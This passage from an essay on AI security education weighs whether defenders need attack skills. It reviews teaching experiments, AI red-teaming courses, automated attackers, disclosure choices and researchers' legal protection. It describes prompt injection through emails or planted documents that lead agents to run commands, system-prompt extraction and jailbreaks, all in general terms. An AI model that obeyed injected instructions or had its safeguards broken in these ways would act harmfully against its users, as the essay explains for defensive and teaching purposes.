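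Anthropic's alternative is a model that classifies each command, and according to Hyrax it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is much better than tired people did, but the figure comes from one set of commands, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers can get past a filter by tuning their text against it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It reports that business customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, which suggests roughly how much confirmation slows work, although customers who chose that mode may have been more productive anyway.

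Asking users fewer, more informative questions might work better. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for being wrong rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. The email assistant could ask the user to approve its whole plan before it opens any mail, and then interrupt only for a new recipient or a payment. The user would still have to check the final message, because a plan made in advance cannot show what an attacker's email will put into that message.

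## Do defenders need to know how to attack?

Many security teachers believe that people who defend systems should learn to attack them. Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. Most AI defences come with no proof of security, so the best evidence about a defence is how well it does against a capable attacker who knows how it works.
2. Staging such an attack takes skill, because a weak attack can fail even against a weak defence.
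3. Defenders therefore need attacking skill.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences, which is good evidence for the first two steps. Designs such as CaMeL do offer a guarantee, but researchers attacked CaMeL and discovered how much harm its guarantee does not cover.

The third step is less clear, because "defenders need attacking skill" could mean any of these:

- **The organisation needs it.** Somebody who works for the firm, or whom it hires, must be able to attack its systems.
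- **Every defensive engineer needs it.** The people who design the email assistant's permissions and filters must be able to attack it themselves.
- **Schools and employers should teach it widely.** Large numbers of students and staff should practise attacks.

The argument supports only the claim that an organisation needs someone who knows how to attack, and a firm could meet that need by hiring one good red-teamer. The claim that every engineer needs this knowledge requires evidence that people who can attack build safer systems. The case for teaching it widely also depends on how many students would misuse it.

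The answer also depends on whether "knowing how to attack" means understanding attacks or being able to carry them out. An engineer can understand that a stranger's email might hijack an AI assistant without being able to write such an email.

### The security mindset

Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* describes a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for live ants. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card. He argued that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

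Four years earlier, Iván Arce and Gary McGraw had made a similar case in *Why Attacking Systems Is a Good Idea*, an introduction to a special issue of a security magazine. Teachers often cite it for the view that defenders need a good knowledge of the attacks their systems may face.

Mink (2009), in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, a German dissertation comparing ways of teaching computer security, adds two analogies. Ciphers became very good only after researchers began to study them openly and publish ways to break them, and carmakers crash cars to make them safer. Both analogies support the claim that organisations need to know how to attack better than the claim that every engineer does, since a carmaker needs a crash laboratory but the person who designs the door locks doesn't have to run it.

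Schneier also suspected that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge. If so, good defenders may often be good attackers because the same people are drawn to both, rather than because practising attacks made them better at defence. Only an experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

### An experiment with two courses

Mink had taught hacking courses at RWTH Aachen University and the University of Mannheim, and set out to test whether such courses worked better than conventional teaching. In March 2007, Mink ran two three-day courses at Aachen, one centred on attack and the other on defence. Mink divided the roughly 40 participants into two groups by their scores on a knowledge test, then randomly assigned the members of each group to one of the two courses.

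Both courses covered the same subjects, from passwords to malicious software, and each subject began with the same half-hour lecture. Only the practical exercises differed. In the session on the Unix operating system, for example, the attack students practised removing the traces of a break-in, while the defence students practised finding them.

At the end, each student played the new administrator of a company computer on which Mink had planted 12 faults. These included weak passwords, an extra account with full control of the machine, and a program that recorded network traffic. The students had to find and repair the faults, then do three set tasks, such as correcting the firewall. Each fault or task was worth one point, with half a point for a partial solution.

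The attack students scored 6.11 out of 15 on average and the defence students 5.70. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.529). If the type of course had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 53% of the time. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from an advantage of about 1.7 points for the attack course to a disadvantage of about 0.9.

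| Prior knowledge | Course | Final test (out of 15) | Knowledge test before (out of 41) | Knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Defence | 5.45 | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| Low | Attack | 5.41 | 13.2 | 26.0 |
| High | Defence | 5.96 | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| High | Attack | 6.82 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

The attack course's lead came entirely from students who already knew a lot about security. Mink considered whether attack training might suit experienced students and defence training might suit beginners, but this pattern was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.489).

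The knowledge test showed a larger difference. Average scores rose by 43.85% in the attack course and 27.88% in the defence course. But Mink reported a significance test only for the final test, so it is unclear how much of this gap was due to chance. Attack students also became more worried about their own computers, which 36.4% considered insecure, compared with 14.3% of defence students.

The two groups searched the computer differently. The attack students tended to look sooner for hidden malicious software and for the program recording network traffic, while the defence students were quicker to check for weak passwords and unnecessary network services. An administrator has to check for all of these problems.

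### Why the result is hard to interpret

Mink found it hard to separate attack from defence, because administrators use many of the same tools as intruders. Students in both courses cracked passwords and scanned networks, and the exercises on firewalls and web applications were identical. This overlap could have hidden a real difference between the two approaches.

Other problems favoured the attack course. The defence course ran first, and its computers kept crashing and running out of disk space. Some exercises ended early, and the lecturers sometimes had no time to go through the answers. By the time the attack course ran a week later, the lecturers had practised their lectures and learned to prevent most of the delays. They also knew which result Mink expected.

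The experiment was also far too small to detect a modest effect. If attack training did add 0.41 points, and scores varied as much as they did in 2007, researchers would need about 400 students in each course to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

Mink compared practising attacks with practising defence, but everyone in the study heard the same lectures on how attacks work. Even a much larger version of the study could not show how well defenders would do if they knew nothing about attacks.

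Mink repeated the experiment at Mannheim and Aachen in early 2008, bringing the total to almost 120 students. The two groups' exercises overlapped less than before, and only the attack students used password crackers. The published accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. Mink's dissertation reports that the second run leaned towards the defence group, but describes the analysis as unfinished. The abstract of *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) reports "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". If the true effect is small or zero, results that lean in different directions are to be expected.

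Security Journey, a company that sells security training, nevertheless cites the 2010 paper as proof in *Why an Offensive Approach to Security Training is Effective*, which lists "an improved ability to write secure software" among the benefits of attack training. In the final test in 2007, students repaired a badly configured computer rather than writing software, and the two groups did about equally well.

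### Other evidence from teaching

*Cyber Security Training 2.0*, a 2025 study by Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues, randomly assigned 28 people to learn about SQL injection through theory alone or through the same theory with practical exercises. The group that did the exercises improved by an average of 5.86 points, compared with 2.21 for the other group. These figures are puzzling because the paper describes a test worth only five points. They may include scores from a second topic that the researchers also taught.

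The exercises had no clear effect on people's ability to apply the idea to an unfamiliar case, which is the skill a defender most needs when facing a new attack. But the test had only one question of this kind, so it could easily have missed an improvement. The practical group also received extra training. The researchers did not compare attack exercises with defence exercises, so their results support hands-on teaching in general rather than attack exercises in particular.

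A study of 75 students at New York University gives some support to the opposite view, that defence should come first (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, 2015). Each student wrote a program to control who could read or change a file, then received everyone's programs and wrote attacks on them. The researchers ran all 325 working attacks against each of the 61 working defences.

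In one study, students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse was not necessarily true. The researchers suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defence, but acknowledge that they did not establish cause and effect. All the students did both tasks in the same order, so the best defenders may simply have been the best programmers.

Many students in the study had assumed, without saying so, that a user would open only one file at a time. An attack that opened several files exposed mistakes in many programs. The attacker's skill was in spotting an assumption that many programmers shared, much as Schneier did with the ant farm.

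In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch (2019) of the US Military Academy argues that even future defenders should learn attack first. Kranch compared attack-based and defence-based teaching materials with published lists of what security students should know. Of 116 core concepts, the attack materials covered 103, the defence materials covered 110, and 97 appeared in both. A course of either kind can therefore teach most of the subject.

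Kranch favours teaching attack mainly as a way to motivate students. Attack exercises often take the form of games, and Kranch cites research in which games made students more engaged. Mink adds that attackers can prove a system insecure by finding one flaw, whereas defenders have no comparably simple way to show success. Students who enjoy a subject may well keep studying it, but Kranch compared course contents and did not measure how well students from either kind of course later defended systems.

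### How far this carries over to AI

Conventional security skills are useful for part of the work because AI products run on conventional software. For example, CodeWall broke into McKinsey's AI platform through SQL injection, and a programmer trained to look for that flaw might have prevented the break-in.

The comparison is weaker for attacks on the model itself. Mink's students looked for known faults that had definite repairs. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection even if the programmer has never attacked a database, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The engineers behind the email assistant have to judge how often an attack would succeed, how much a filter would help and what damage could still occur. They probably need to understand attacks more than programmers who can rely on a safe standard method.

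Different attacks on AI systems also require different skills. Designing a gradient attack on an image classifier takes mathematics and programming, whereas the most successful participant in Gray Swan's first contest was a lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Training in one kind of attack may not help much with the other.

Courses on AI security already include attack exercises. In *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), students use prompt injection against a review site, get applications to reveal their hidden prompts, and try to break models' safety rules. They also plant a document that causes an agent to run a command on a computer when the agent retrieves it. This attack exploits both a model that follows instructions in text it should treat only as information and a tool with too much power. Students who see both weaknesses may realise that they can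 limit the tool even if they cannot stop the model from following such instructions.

Contests can reward defence as well as attack. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a competition that made writing defences part of the challenge, unlike an earlier prompt-injection contest in which the organisers supplied them. This format is closer to a defender's job because it gives participants a reason to make their defences as strong as possible.

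Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Mink's on AI security. A useful one would randomly assign engineers to practise either attacks or secure design for the same number of hours, then have each engineer build an email assistant. Independent attackers who knew the designs would try to break the assistants, and the researchers would check that the assistants could still handle email. That would measure whether attack training leads to safer systems, which none of the studies above did.

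### Could specialists or machines do the attacking?

A firm can hire specialists instead of training its own engineers. One good reason to do so is that people may test their own work less severely than an outsider would, as the developers of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke seem to have done. Self-testing can still catch poor work. In the New York class, students who broke their own programs had generally written bad ones.

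But specialists usually arrive after the engineers have made the main design decisions, such as whether an assistant that reads strangers' mail may also send messages without approval. The firm's staff also have to choose the specialists, interpret the success rates they report, and check that a repair blocks more than the exact wording used in the test. All of this requires a sound understanding of attacks, but not expert skill at carrying them out.

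Automated attackers may make it less important for defenders to know how to attack. GPT-Red already finds attacks that OpenAI's human testers missed. Most firms cannot use it, however, and a firm with a weaker tool needs somebody who can recognise its limits. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains one way such a tool can go wrong. An attacker model learns from its successes, so it learns nothing if every attempt against a strong target fails. The researchers solved this by training the attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models, and found that the choice of intermediate models was critical.

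The resulting attacker showed that leading models and defences were still vulnerable. An engineer who had seen only the failed attempts might have concluded that the target was secure. *Climbing the Hill* warns that testing with weak attackers can create a false sense of security. Even with better tools, people will need to decide what to attack and judge whether the attacker was strong enough for its failure to be evidence of security.

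Course time is also limited, so teaching attacks leaves less of it for permissions, monitoring and recovery from a break-in. Kranch found that attack-based materials cover monitoring and recovery in less depth. CaMeL's designers drew on established ideas about controlling programs and data as well as on knowledge of prompt injection. Mink recommends attack training as an addition to conventional teaching, and most of the introductory university courses Mink surveyed already covered a balanced mix of topics.

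A reasonable division of labour for the email assistant would have every engineer understand the main attacks and try a few in a safe setting, while a smaller group, inside or outside the firm, learns to test defences properly. The evidence does not support requiring every engineer to become an expert attacker.

### Students who misuse what they learn

The most serious objection to teaching attack skills widely is that some students will use them to commit crimes. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* examined computer logs and student surveys after attack exercises and found a potentially high risk that students would use the skills improperly or illegally. It still strongly recommends teaching attack alongside defence.

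Teachers can reduce the risk in several ways. Mink's courses covered law and ethics on the first day and disconnected the classroom from the wider network during dangerous exercises. Some teachers have students sign an agreement not to misuse the methods, and some American universities check applicants for a criminal record. These precautions make the rules clear and prevent accidents, but Mink gives no evidence that they stop a student who intends to break the law.

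How much harm a course adds also depends on what students could learn without it. Mink recalls that in 1995 Dan Farmer's employer dismissed him for releasing SATAN, a program that searched networked computers for weaknesses. Critics feared that such tools would let anyone carry out attacks, but administrators now use similar scanners routinely. Simple jailbreaks and injections are easy to find online, so a class that explains them gives a determined criminal little help, though one that trained students to develop new attacks on commercial agents would give much more.

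AI courses can avoid some of the danger by using openly available models and invented data on the university's own computers. Students can learn how an email with injected instructions works without using a real inbox.

### How much to publish

Researchers who publish attacks face a similar problem, because they cannot choose their readers. The balance of risks depends on what they release.

| What researchers publish | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers |
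|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the weakness | They can design systems to limit the damage | They get an idea, but still have to write an attack that works |
| Working attack text | They can test their own products and repairs | They can use it at once on any product that is still vulnerable |
| An automated attacker | They can search their own products for new attacks | They can produce new attacks on targets of their choice |

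The case for openness is old. Mink cites an 1868 book by Hobbs on lock construction, which argued that thieves already knew locks' weaknesses and that honest people needed to know them too. The argument applies well to explanations of how an attack works. It is weaker for working attack text, because anyone can copy a paragraph, whereas picking a lock takes practice. According to Adnan Khan, the intruder behind the Cline break-in copied a test that Khan had published about a week earlier.

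The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena were more cautious. They publicly released 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones, and gave more to participating companies. OpenAI went further with GPT-Red, keeping the attacker private but describing how it was trained.

Both decisions are defensible. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so an attack text may remain useful to criminals long after its release. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking how strong GPT-Red is, and it prevents a small firm building an email assistant from testing its product with the best attacks. Companies that join the contests gain an advantage over those that do not. Secrecy also does not stop others from discovering the same attacks, as another research group did with GPT-Red's "fake chain-of-thought" attack.

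A common compromise is to tell the affected company privately and publish after a fixed period, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their method for extracting books. A deadline gives the company a reason to act, but it works best when there is a specific flaw to fix. If an attack still works after the deadline, as theirs did on some systems, researchers can publish the mechanism and success rate, and give the full attacks only to people who can show they need them for testing.

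### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a system without its owner's permission may break the law even if they mean no harm. Legal protection for good-faith research is incomplete and differs between countries.

A law aimed at criminals can also alarm researchers. In 2007 Germany made it an offence to make, distribute or possess "hacker tools", a term the law left vague. Three people, including a professor who used such tools in class, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Mink, the court rejected the complaint as inadmissible in May 2009 but explained that the law does not cover tools with a legitimate security purpose, and that people who use them for lawful work lack the necessary criminal intent. The decision reassured teachers and professional testers, but it did not allow anyone to test other people's systems uninvited.

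In May 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. This policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher. Copyright law also restricts bypassing the technical locks on software. In October 2024, officials renewed an exemption for security research until October 2027, but declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. Some AI red-teamers therefore have less protection than people who test conventional software.

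AI companies can also close a researcher's account, since jailbreaking a model usually breaks their terms of service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Contests and bug bounties permit testing on a limited set of targets. A researcher who wants to test anything else should get the owner's written consent first, or test a copy of an openly available model on their own computer.
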